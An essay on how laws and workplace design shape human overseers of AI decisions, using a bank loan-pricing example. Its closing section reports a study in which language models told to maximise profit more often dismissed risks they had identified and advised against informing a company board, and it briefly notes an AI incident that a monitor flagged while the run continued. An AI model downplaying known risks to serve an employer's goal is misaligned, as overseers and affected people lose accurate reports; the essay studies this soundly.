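News reports and lawsuits are a poor guide to how often overseers give way to their employers, because people are more likely to talk about some outcomes than others. A naviHealth coordinator who approved ten extra days and heard nothing more about it would have no reason to call a reporter, and neither would a safety researcher whose manager agreed to postpone an unannounced launch.

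Suppose that overseers at a company object to 100 decisions in a year and get their way in 90. If five of the ten who lose eventually talk to a journalist, but only one of the 90 who win does, public accounts will greatly understate how often objections succeed. Agreements that bar former staff from criticising a company can have the opposite effect, because they keep defeats from becoming public.

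Even a complete list of objections would leave out overseers who saw a problem and decided not to raise it. Day's colleagues who cleared their cases quickly may have agreed with the nurses, or they may have looked at the dashboard and stopped asking questions, and their records would look the same either way. It is even harder to count how often the employer's goal and the principle conflicted, because someone would first have to review the cases nobody contested and work out which were wrong.

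## Laws that say what human review must involve

A law can change an overseer's choice by making the unfair decision unprofitable for the employer. The European Court of Justice did this in 2011 with its Test-Achats ruling. Insurers had charged men and women different premiums because the sexes differed in accident rates and life expectancy. The court struck down the exemption in the EU's equal-treatment directive that allowed this, and from 21 December 2012 insurers could not use sex to set premiums on new contracts, however well it predicted claims. The same directive forbids the bank to charge a woman 12% and a man with the same record 9%.

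But the bank pays the penalty, while the officer bears the trouble of overriding the AI. Unless the bank passes some of its risk on to him, the penalty doesn't change his incentives. Laws on human review try to help more directly by giving overseers some standing to resist. An overseer needs authority to override, time to review the case, independence from commercial targets and protection from retaliation, but few laws provide more than two of these.

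### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns how providers build high-risk systems. The design must let overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is the only psychological tendency the article names, and it is different from an officer's wish to please his manager by approving the 12% offer.

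Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A deployer that breaches the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or restricts the targets an overseer may have. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities to carry out oversight. A bank could therefore comply by giving a trained officer full authority to override the system, even if it also assigns him 96 files a day. A regulator might reply that "necessary support" includes enough time, and that authority means little if an officer loses his bonus for using it. Both readings are plausible, and no court has had to choose between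 them.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, which include most credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### When a signature counts as a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can usually still demand human intervention and contest the result.

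The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person as cheaply as possible, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had decided. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of solely automated decisions, so the case depended partly on whether humans had really made them. Uber said that a specialist risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not accept it, because Uber had not shown what the team's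 employees were qualified to judge and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The judges considered the human part in these decisions little more than symbolic.

The ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which knows what its reviewers did. But the decision depended on what the reviewers knew and did, so the same reasoning would have given the drivers little help if Uber had documented a careful review by well-qualified staff whose bonuses rose with every account they closed.

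In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Because SCHUFA was a separate company, the ruling does not settle how the same reasoning applies to a model that the bank runs itself.

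### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 AI law, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs and loans. A tool meets that standard only if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided:

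- an independent review of substantial information other than the AI's output
- the time reasonably necessary for that review
- the authority to carry it out
- expertise in the subject
- a decision that departed from the AI's output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the AI's scores. The presumption applies to her because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review. A manager who just hires the first person on the ranked list cannot rebut the presumption.

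The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to this approach while it was still a draft. The October draft applied the presumption when the decision agreed with the AI's output. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same answer as the tool on her own. He also thought the presumption would weaken the incentive to have a human review at all.

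Crenshaw is right that agreement with the AI proves little, since a coin toss between two applicants would match its choice half the time. The passages Staney quotes from the adopted rules avoid this problem by relying on whether the decision-maker saw the output, but they catch more careful reviewers. His point about incentives is weaker, because an employer gains from a real review if it keeps evidence of one.

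Overrides can also be misleading evidence of human review. If an officer overrode a fair model to favour local applicants over foreign ones, his many overrides would help to show that he exercised judgment, even though he exercised it unfairly. An employer might encourage a few harmless overrides just to have them on record.

If the bank rebuts the presumption, the law's duties of disclosure and review don't apply to the decision. If it can't, it must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and offer a human review, which it has to finish within 45 days of a request. A bank might find it cheaper to explain and review decisions than to rebut the presumption. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications and refuses 300. Giving every file the 20-minute check instead of the five-minute one would take 250 extra hours. If 12% of the refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes an hour,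 the reviews would take only 36 hours, though the bank would also have to pay for sending notices. On these invented figures, the law would give 36 people a better second review, but the first check of each application would be as hurried as before.

### Who carries out the second look in Colorado

Colorado law requires the person who reviews an adverse decision to have authority to approve, change or override it, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). The reviewer must also have training, consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the AI's output. Applicants can demand this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the employer's costs can limit their protection.

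The attorney general's first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), addressed pressure from employers unusually openly. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The draft barred upper management from steering the reviewer's decision and required the employer to protect her from retaliation. It also required records of what evidence she had, why she decided as she did and when she did the review, with timestamps that would show if a doctor had signed 50 denials in ten seconds.

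This was the August text. Staney's account of the adopted version confirms the deadlines and a ban on using AI to help with the review, but it doesn't mention steering or retaliation. In October, Crenshaw still complained that the human review provision was more prescriptive than the statute.

Even under the August draft, a reviewer could approve a decision without considering whether the rule behind it was fair. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, so she confirms the refusal and needs to do nothing more. She does not have to judge whether the threshold is fair. A pricing model that charges women more because they accept higher offers is also working as designed, so it could pass the same review. The draft adds that the company remains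 liable under other laws, but that liability would be enforced only after the reviewer had approved the decision.

The 12% offer might not even reach a human reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law covers price differences only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to a service, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. A woman who accepts 12% has received her loan. She could argue that the higher price changed her access to credit, but she would first have to find out that the man paid 9%.

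ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, which is far more than the bank earns from one overpriced loan. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation, so a bank that expects a warning first has less reason to be careful. Enforcement is also on hold because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in court. The pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, and Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December.

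### California's two sets of rules

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) draws on law firms' analyses to describe employers' main duty under the law. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

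This reverses the usual default. Under Amazon's old system, software generated dismissals that went ahead unless a supervisor stopped them. Under SB 947, a dismissal based primarily on the software can't go ahead until someone has found independent support for it.

However, the support may be less independent than it looks, because a manager's written evaluation may rest on the same productivity figures as the software. The act also doesn't appear to give the reviewer a minimum amount of time or separate her from the managers who want the dismissal. It bans retaliation, but SmarterArticles does not say that the ban protects a reviewer who refuses to corroborate.

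The penalty is small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the act. If Amazon had violated such a law once in each of the roughly 300 dismissals it reported for its Baltimore warehouse, it would have owed at most $150,000. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a company of that size.

California's privacy regulations include rules on automated decisions that cover lending and hiring and take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. As with the GDPR, a business can avoid the rules by involving a human, but California's regulations at least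 define what that person has to do.

California's regulations are less helpful on unfair prices because they cover only whether a service is provided or denied. They don't cover the 12% rate that the bank charges a woman, since the bank did give her the loan.

### Protection for an overseer who refuses

The GDPR protects data protection officers more strongly than the AI Act protects people who oversee AI. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, a company may not instruct its data protection officer, who monitors how it handles personal data, on how to carry out her tasks. It may not dismiss or penalise her for performing them, and it must give her the necessary resources and ensure that her other duties create no conflict of interest. The AI Act gives none of these guarantees to a loan officer who oversees an AI, although he may face a conflict of interest every day.

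The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to extending these protections to overseers. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, and member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. In the acceptance model, this protection lowers k, the personal burden of an override. The directive doesn't stop platforms from setting commercial targets for these staff.

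Elsewhere, overseers have to rely on laws that protect whistleblowers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive forbids employers from dismissing, demoting or giving a bad appraisal to someone for reporting a breach of certain EU laws, now including the AI Act. If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another reason. The directive also covers data protection and consumer protection but not equal treatment, though member states may add it.

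These laws protect reporting, which is different from overriding. An officer who tells the compliance department that the pricing model breaks data protection law by charging women more has made a report. If he overrides every such offer without telling anyone and misses his margin target, his manager can probably mark him down for missing the target. He is also in a weak position if he complains in early 2027 that he lacks the authority Article 26 requires, because the bank doesn't have to give it to him until December.

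California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports only that a model is dishonest or discriminatory, unless the company has also broken the law's own rules.

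| Law | Authority to override | Enough time | Independence from commercial targets | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if "support" includes it | No | For reporting a breach |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, in regulators' guidelines | No | No | For reporting a breach |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Enough staff | No | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 and rules | Yes | As evidence of a real review | Ban on steering in the August draft | In the August draft |
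| California SB 947 | Yes, by refusing to corroborate | No | No | Unclear for reviewers |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | No | No | No |

Lawmakers have agreed most readily that reviewers should have authority, which affects an employer little if nobody uses it. Colorado's August draft came closest to requiring that reviewers be independent, but a ban on steering them would not necessarily rule out a bonus for the whole branch, which management could use to reward the results it wanted without interfering in individual decisions.

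### Do these duties make weak review respectable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring them to try makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks every decision, and can blame that human if a decision turns out badly.

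Other researchers had described parts of this problem earlier, according to SmarterArticles. In 2019, Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people serve as a rubber stamp, and warned that rules for automated decisions may not apply to them. Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control. In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, which suggests that the public would also blame the human reviewer.

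Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it. This puts the burden on the agency before anyone suffers harm, whereas Colorado's presumption applies to decisions already made.

His claim about people's abilities is too general for the evidence. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment mostly ignored both AIs, which is a different failure from rubber-stamping. The business students who reviewed loans learned to improve on a biased model once they had feedback. People's ability to oversee an AI seems to depend heavily on their information and incentives, and a law can influence both.

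Some legal scholars reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a human. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles a person can play, such as showing respect for the people affected, taking responsibility or slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend the person to play, since the same person may be good at one and bad at another. This is a fair answer for an appeal, where an applicant may value talking to someone who can change the result, but it does little to help a woman who never learns that she was overcharged.

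Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He proposes safeguards that democracies use for officials, including limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. This approach addresses Green's objection better than another training requirement would, because it doesn't assume that the overseer is reliable. It also costs more, and none of the laws in the table requires all of these safeguards.

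If the law stopped requiring human review, a bank would probably keep the model and save the officer's salary. Green's proposal avoids this by restricting the model itself, but he wrote about governments, and voters don't decide what software a private lender uses. Article 27 of the AI Act offers a partial substitute. Before a bank first uses a high-risk credit-scoring system, it must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, describe how humans will oversee the system, and notify the authorities of the results. It does not have to prove that the oversight works or get approval before using the system.

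## Designing the overseer's role and checking that it works

An employer can set a higher standard for oversight than the law does, but the right remedy depends on why overseers let unfair decisions through. If a loan officer approved the woman's 12% offer because he never saw the man's 9% offer, he needs to see both. If he saw both and approved hers to reach the branch's target, more information will not change his decision.

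*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four requirements for effective oversight that the EDPS adopted. The fourth is "fitting intentions", defined as intentions that fit the overseer's role "or some other relevant standard". An overseer who meets the first three requirements but is unwilling to make the effort lacks the fourth, and is therefore still ineffective.

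This definition gives the employer a lot of influence, because the employer writes the role. If a bank describes the officer's job as protecting its margin, approving the 12% offer fits the role well. The approval fails only by another standard, such as discrimination law.

The table matches common measures to the causes they address and grades the evidence for each. A measure counts as tested if an experiment varied it and recorded what people decided, inferred if the evidence comes from a different setting, and proposed if it rests on an argument or an early pilot.

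| Measure | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule on which goal gives way | Doubt about what the employer wants | Inferred |
| Pay that does not punish overrides | Self-interest | Tested for effort and accuracy, inferred for fairness |
| Reporting line outside the business unit | Pressure from a manager | Inferred |
| More time per case | Workload | Inferred |
| Second reviewer | One person's mistakes or preferences | Proposed |
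| Training | Lack of knowledge | Tested against automation bias, with poor results |
| Moral exercises | Lack of reflection | Proposed, with three pilots |
| Feedback on outcomes | Not knowing whether the advice was good | Partly tested |

Gaudeul and colleagues draw five recommendations from the Joint Research Centre study. They want employers to guide their organisational norms, review overrides, reserve overrides for matters only humans can judge, give overseers feedback, and monitor final outcomes. They phrase all five as questions beginning "How might we", and their experiment tested none of them.

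### Writing down which goal gives way

An officer who is told to be fair and to meet the target has to settle any conflict between the two himself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) shows how people act when their role is vague. In the study, 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked 82 exam answers. They had 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer, to check whether the AI had awarded points correctly.

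Most of them began by regrading everything but soon found this impossible. Some then wanted to look for unearned points, while others wanted to find students whom the AI would wrongly fail. All four groups also talked about choosing whatever was quickest or most fun to check. One participant felt bad about lowering students' marks, while another enjoyed the task more because he was trying to save students from failing.

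A study of twelve volunteers can't show how common each reaction is, and none of the volunteers had an employer with money at stake. But they had all heard the same instructions and still came up with different aims. They asked for clearer roles, and two groups designed screens without an accept or reject button for each answer, because such buttons would draw them back into grading. A bank should be careful about copying that design, because if offers go out without anyone pressing "accept", any offer the officer doesn't open will reach the customer unchecked.

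Even a detailed role description can leave out how overseers should choose between their employer's goals and responsible-AI principles. Gaube and colleagues fill in a template for a firm whose AI scores recorded job interviews. The hiring manager must check whether each applicant's score is adequate, and also answers to a group leader for finishing the task successfully and quickly. The template lists discrimination as a risk and includes an instruction for overseers to intervene according to their training, duties and discretion. It doesn't specify what the manager should do when a careful check would delay the hiring.

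A bank could write a more useful rule for its loan officers:

- No officer may approve a price that depends on gender, whatever the effect on margin.
- An officer who suspects such a price but cannot establish it must hold the offer and send it to the compliance department, which decides within two working days.
- Held offers do not count against the officer's targets.

The rule specifies which goal gives way and who decides the hard cases. Its last line matters as much as the first, since an officer who is penalized for every delay will soon stop suspecting anything. The screen must also offer a "hold" option. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that people without a meaningful choice also felt they knew less about the situation.

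The evidence for written rules is indirect. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre interviews said they would follow company policy, which is encouraging if the policy is fair, but nobody observed whether they did. A specific ban worked best in the die-roll experiments, but it was applied to language models, not human overseers.

Gaudeul and colleagues point out that an organisation's unwritten rules can defeat its formal oversight. A manager who every Friday praises the officer with the highest margin may influence staff more than a policy they read once. Their advice to reserve overrides for matters that only humans can judge needs an exception. Taken literally, it would rule out an override in the case of the 12% offer, because software can compare two prices at least as well as an officer can.

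### Pay, managers and time

A bank can keep a margin target without punishing overrides. If an officer lowers the woman's rate from 12% to 9% because the higher price was unfair, the bank can credit him with the full €300 when it calculates his target. He then gains nothing by keeping the unfair price. But he could also lower fair prices for customers he likes without losing credit toward his target, so someone has to check his reasons.

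Removing a penalty is safer than adding a reward, because a bank that paid officers for each override would probably get more overrides, including bad ones. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, bonuses similarly led some people to claim work they had not done.

An organization can address pressure from a manager by having the overseer report to someone outside the business unit. For example, the compliance department could appraise the officer's oversight work, so that the branch manager cannot lower his rating for an override. The salary experiments make this plausible, but they did not test whether people resist more when the boss has no power over their career, because every boss in them had that power.

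Moving the overseer away from the branch has drawbacks too. He hears less about the local factory that is about to close, and he may still share in a bonus that depends on the whole bank's profit. The layered oversight that Gaube and colleagues recommend avoids this trade-off. In their hiring example, the manager stays in place, and technicians or compliance officers can stop the AI's evaluations altogether.

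More time per case helps only if it doesn't come out of other cases. Suppose an officer has 480 minutes for 96 files and gives the eight most serious ones the full 20-minute check. The other 88 then get about three and a half minutes each instead of five. This may be a sensible trade, but the bank should make it openly. The evidence that extra time helps people notice bias is thin, because it comes from the nine students in Luong's lending experiment.

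Reviewers also need spare capacity for a rush. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider an incident at an AI company that sets off 5,000 automatic warnings. If staff can review 50 a week, roughly the rate at Anthropic, they would need almost two years to review them all. They recommend measuring the whole time from when an AI acts to when a human remedies the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged the AI's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

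### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on who must agree to an override. Suppose an officer catches 25% of unfair offers, and an equally able colleague checks the same files independently. Together they will stop 44% of unfair offers if either can override alone, but only 6% if an override needs both signatures.

Two officers may also work less carefully because they rely on each other. If each then catches 12%, the pair will catch 23%, slightly fewer than one careful officer would. Gaube and colleagues came across this risk when they applied their template to hiring, where two people formally shared oversight and each could leave it to the other. They recommend defining the two roles more clearly.

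The calculation assumes that the two officers make unrelated mistakes. Officers who share a branch bonus may both approve the 12% offer for the same reason, in which case the second review would not catch the first officer's mistake. The second officer should therefore come from another branch and decide before seeing the first officer's decision.

The bank could also limit how long each reviewer serves, one of the safeguards in Laux's idea of institutionalised distrust. Reviewers who rotate have less time to befriend the people whose work they check, but the bank loses some of their experience. The proposal comes from political and legal theory, and we can only guess how it would affect officers with a sales target.

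### Training, moral exercises and practice

Training can teach an officer to recognize a biased recommendation, but it has a poor record of preventing automation bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review in which even experts followed incorrect automated advice, and training or instructions did not prevent it.

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes exercises meant to improve judgment and motives directly. They draw on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants read about an AI application, write down its possible risks, pick the one they consider most serious, and recommend a remedy. Sitting in a circle, each participant reads their notes aloud without explaining them while the others write down what they hear. Finally, each person chooses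 a recommendation that someone else made.

Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in 2024, with a company, a group of AI researchers and a group of students. The participants judged an application as a whole rather than reviewing its recommendations one by one for an employer, so the pilots cannot show whether the exercises lead to better overrides.

The format could still help at the bank. If everyone has to read out a written concern, officers who took their colleagues' silence for approval may discover that several of those colleagues object. This is less likely if the branch manager is in the circle.

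Overseers also need practice to keep their skills. Gan and Gan describe an observational study of doctors who began using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. Lost skill is one explanation, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

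An employer has a financial reason to let such skills fade. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation pays to keep its reviewers in practice so that they can take over if an automated checker fails. When the checker first fails, the reviewers catch 50% of errors if the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors, but 23% if it bears only 30% of that harm. A bank bears only part of the harm, for example, when customers it has overcharged never complain.

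Gan and Gan suggest rules like those for nuclear reactor operators in the United States, who must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter and pass a test every year. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties. A bank could likewise have officers decide some files before seeing the model's recommendation, and count how often they do so. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots practise manual flying, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was not well equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

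### Feedback on outcomes

Overseers can learn from feedback, but in lending it arrives late and incomplete. Gaudeul and colleagues note that it takes time to see whether a loan is repaid, that circumstances change meanwhile, and that nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Luong's students did improve on a biased model, but all of them received feedback, so the improvement could have come from feedback, practice or both.

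Feedback can also go from the overseer to the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether a company feeds human disagreements into updates of its system. This makes sense if the humans were right. If officers override more rejections of men because they prefer men, a model trained on each override as a correction will learn the same preference. The bank therefore has to check the overrides before training the model on them.

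### Comparing overrides between groups

A company can claim to have good oversight without checking any decisions. In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether someone has warned the overseer about trusting the AI too much and whether there is a stop button. A bank could tick both boxes even if its officers approved every unfair offer.

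The most obvious thing to check is whom the overrides help. Suppose the bank's model rejected 500 men and 500 women last year. Officers overrode 60 of the men's rejections and 30 of the women's, so the override rates were 12% and 6%. Chance alone would produce some difference, and the standard error gives an idea of how large a difference to expect:

standard error = √[(0.12 × 0.88)/500 + (0.06 × 0.94)/500] ≈ 0.018

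The gap of 6 percentage points is about 3.3 times its standard error of 1.8 points, a ratio called z. If the officers' decisions had nothing to do with gender, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The bank should investigate, but the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone is biased, because officers who treated men and women alike could have produced the same totals, as the table shows.

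| Type of loan | Men's rejections overridden | Women's rejections overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 55 of 250 (22%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Personal | 5 of 250 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| All | 60 of 500 (12%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

Here the gap exists only because more of the rejected men had asked for business loans, but it may still be a problem. Officers have good reason to override rejections of business customers more often if those customers often bring new contracts that were not in the model's data. But if officers do it just because they enjoy talking to entrepreneurs, they are putting women at a disadvantage without meaning to. Someone has to read the files to find out which reason applies.

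Drawing conclusions about one officer is much harder. If 20 officers shared these 1,000 rejections equally, each saw 25 men and 25 women. For a single officer, the same 6-point gap would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. A bank that tests 40 unbiased officers separately at the usual 5% threshold should also expect to wrongly flag about two of them.

Override records don't cover the 12% offer if the officer accepts it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore want companies to test the fairness of outcomes after the human has decided, as well as the fairness of the model. The bank would compare the final prices for men and women with the same record. This would reveal the overcharge whether the model, the officer or both had caused it.

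### Testing overseers with seeded cases

Outcome monitoring finds patterns, but a bank may also want to know whether its officers would stop a particular kind of unfairness. It can test this by mixing seeded cases, which have a known fault, into their ordinary files. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays during their normal work. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are already known to whoever is testing the laboratory, or face sanctions.

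Suppose the bank plants 40 unfair offers at one branch and officers catch ten. The catch rate is 25%, but with so few offers, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 40%. If the officers then took a course and caught 14 of another 40, the bank could not tell whether the course had helped. With 400 planted offers and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between about 21% and 29%.

The test also has to include fair offers because, as Gan and Gan point out, someone who rejects everything would otherwise appear to detect problems perfectly. If the officers override 25% of the fair offers too, they cannot tell the two apart. If they override only 5% of the fair ones, their sensitivity is about 1. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to find a serious weakness but not a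 small decline.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even where the AI was right. What people think of an AI's output should therefore be measured separately from what they do about it.

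The bank could use this difference to find out whether officers lack skill or willingness. Compliance staff could show them some offers privately and ask only whether the prices are fair. If officers identify 80% of the unfair offers there but override only 25% of unfair offers at work, they can recognize unfair prices but something at work is stopping them from acting. The bank should then examine its targets before it pays for another training course.

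Even in large numbers, seeded cases measure only how well people detect the faults that someone thought to plant. Officers who catch gender pricing may still miss a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for nationality. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday performance. The bank must also remove every planted offer before it becomes a real contract.

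### How monitoring can go wrong

Officers who know that the bank compares override rates for men and women can close the reported gap without becoming fairer. In the example above, they could do this by overriding another 30 rejections of women without reading them, or by no longer overriding 30 rejections of men who deserved a loan.

The employer can also game the test. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. A bank that wants to impress its regulator could nearly double its catch rate by planting larger errors. It would be better if someone who gains nothing from a high score chose the cases.

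A more serious risk is that monitoring discourages the overrides it is supposed to improve. Gaudeul and colleagues say that companies should document and monitor overrides and require an explanation for each. This helps to expose an officer who favours local customers. But if only overrides need an explanation, an officer can avoid extra work and attention by accepting everything. In the acceptance model, the requirement raises k, the burden of an override, so officers will let more of the 12% offers through.

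The bank can instead ask for memos on both overrides and decisions where officers didn't override. In the example, officers made 90 overrides, and a 15-minute memo on each would take 22.5 hours. Memos on a random 9% of all 1,000 decisions would take the same time and give officers no reason to avoid overriding. But only about eight of those memos would concern an override, so the bank would take longer to find out why men benefited more. It could reduce this delay by requesting extra memos once the totals show a large gap.

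It also matters who sees the results. A branch manager who receives a monthly list of overrides by officer can see who is costing him margin, and the list may pressure officers in the same way that Cigna's dashboard pressured its doctors. The compliance department needs individual records to look for bias, but the manager needs only branch totals. Punishing officers for every missed seeded case would also be a mistake, because they would start to override on weaker evidence and reject more fair offers.

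### Do AI reviewers avoid the conflict?

An AI reviewer has no bonus, career or colleagues to please, but it may not resolve the conflict because it still works under instructions that the employer wrote. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how much one paragraph of such instructions matters.

So gave eight language models the role of a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read a document with an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four in successive quarters. Every document also included a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. The model then rated the risk and recommended whether to inform the board.

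In some trials, the instructions also gave the model the primary objective of maximising the company's profitability. The same paragraph stated that the company would judge it on avoiding both needless alarms and missed risks. A third version stated what each mistake would cost.

| Instructions | Recommended informing the board | Change in share of judgments that dismissed the risk |
|---|---|---|
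| No stated objective | 74.4% | none |
| Maximise profitability | 60.5% | +6.8 points |
| Maximise profitability, with the costs of both mistakes | 66.0% | +5.4 points |

The models' written reasoning identified the risk more than 99% of the time, with or without the profit objective. With the objective, the reasoning more often used financial arguments to dismiss the risk, much like the officer who sees that the 12% offer is unfair but finds a reason to approve it.

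Milder wording had similar effects in a second experiment with four models. Telling the models to maximise efficiency raised dismissive judgments by 9.7 points, as did telling them to maximise growth. An objective that mentioned only safety made almost no difference. An objective that combined profit with safety raised dismissive judgments by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance, so adding "and be safe" to a profit goal may not cancel its effect.

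These results don't show that AI reviewers are worse than people. So's study had no human comparison group, and its models reviewed company documents for safety and compliance risks rather than another AI's recommendations for unfairness. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a dismissive judgment was not necessarily wrong. When the danger was obvious, every model reported it regardless of its instructions. A bank could apply this by replacing "treat customers fairly" with an explicit ban on pricing by gender, which leaves less to interpret.

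The models also differed a great deal. The profit objective barely changed the judgments of three models, but it raised the share of dismissive judgments from OpenAI's o4-mini by about 21 percentage points. In a small follow-up, this increase shrank to about 3 points when So had o4-mini reason for longer. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, and a bank would have to test the one it plans to use.

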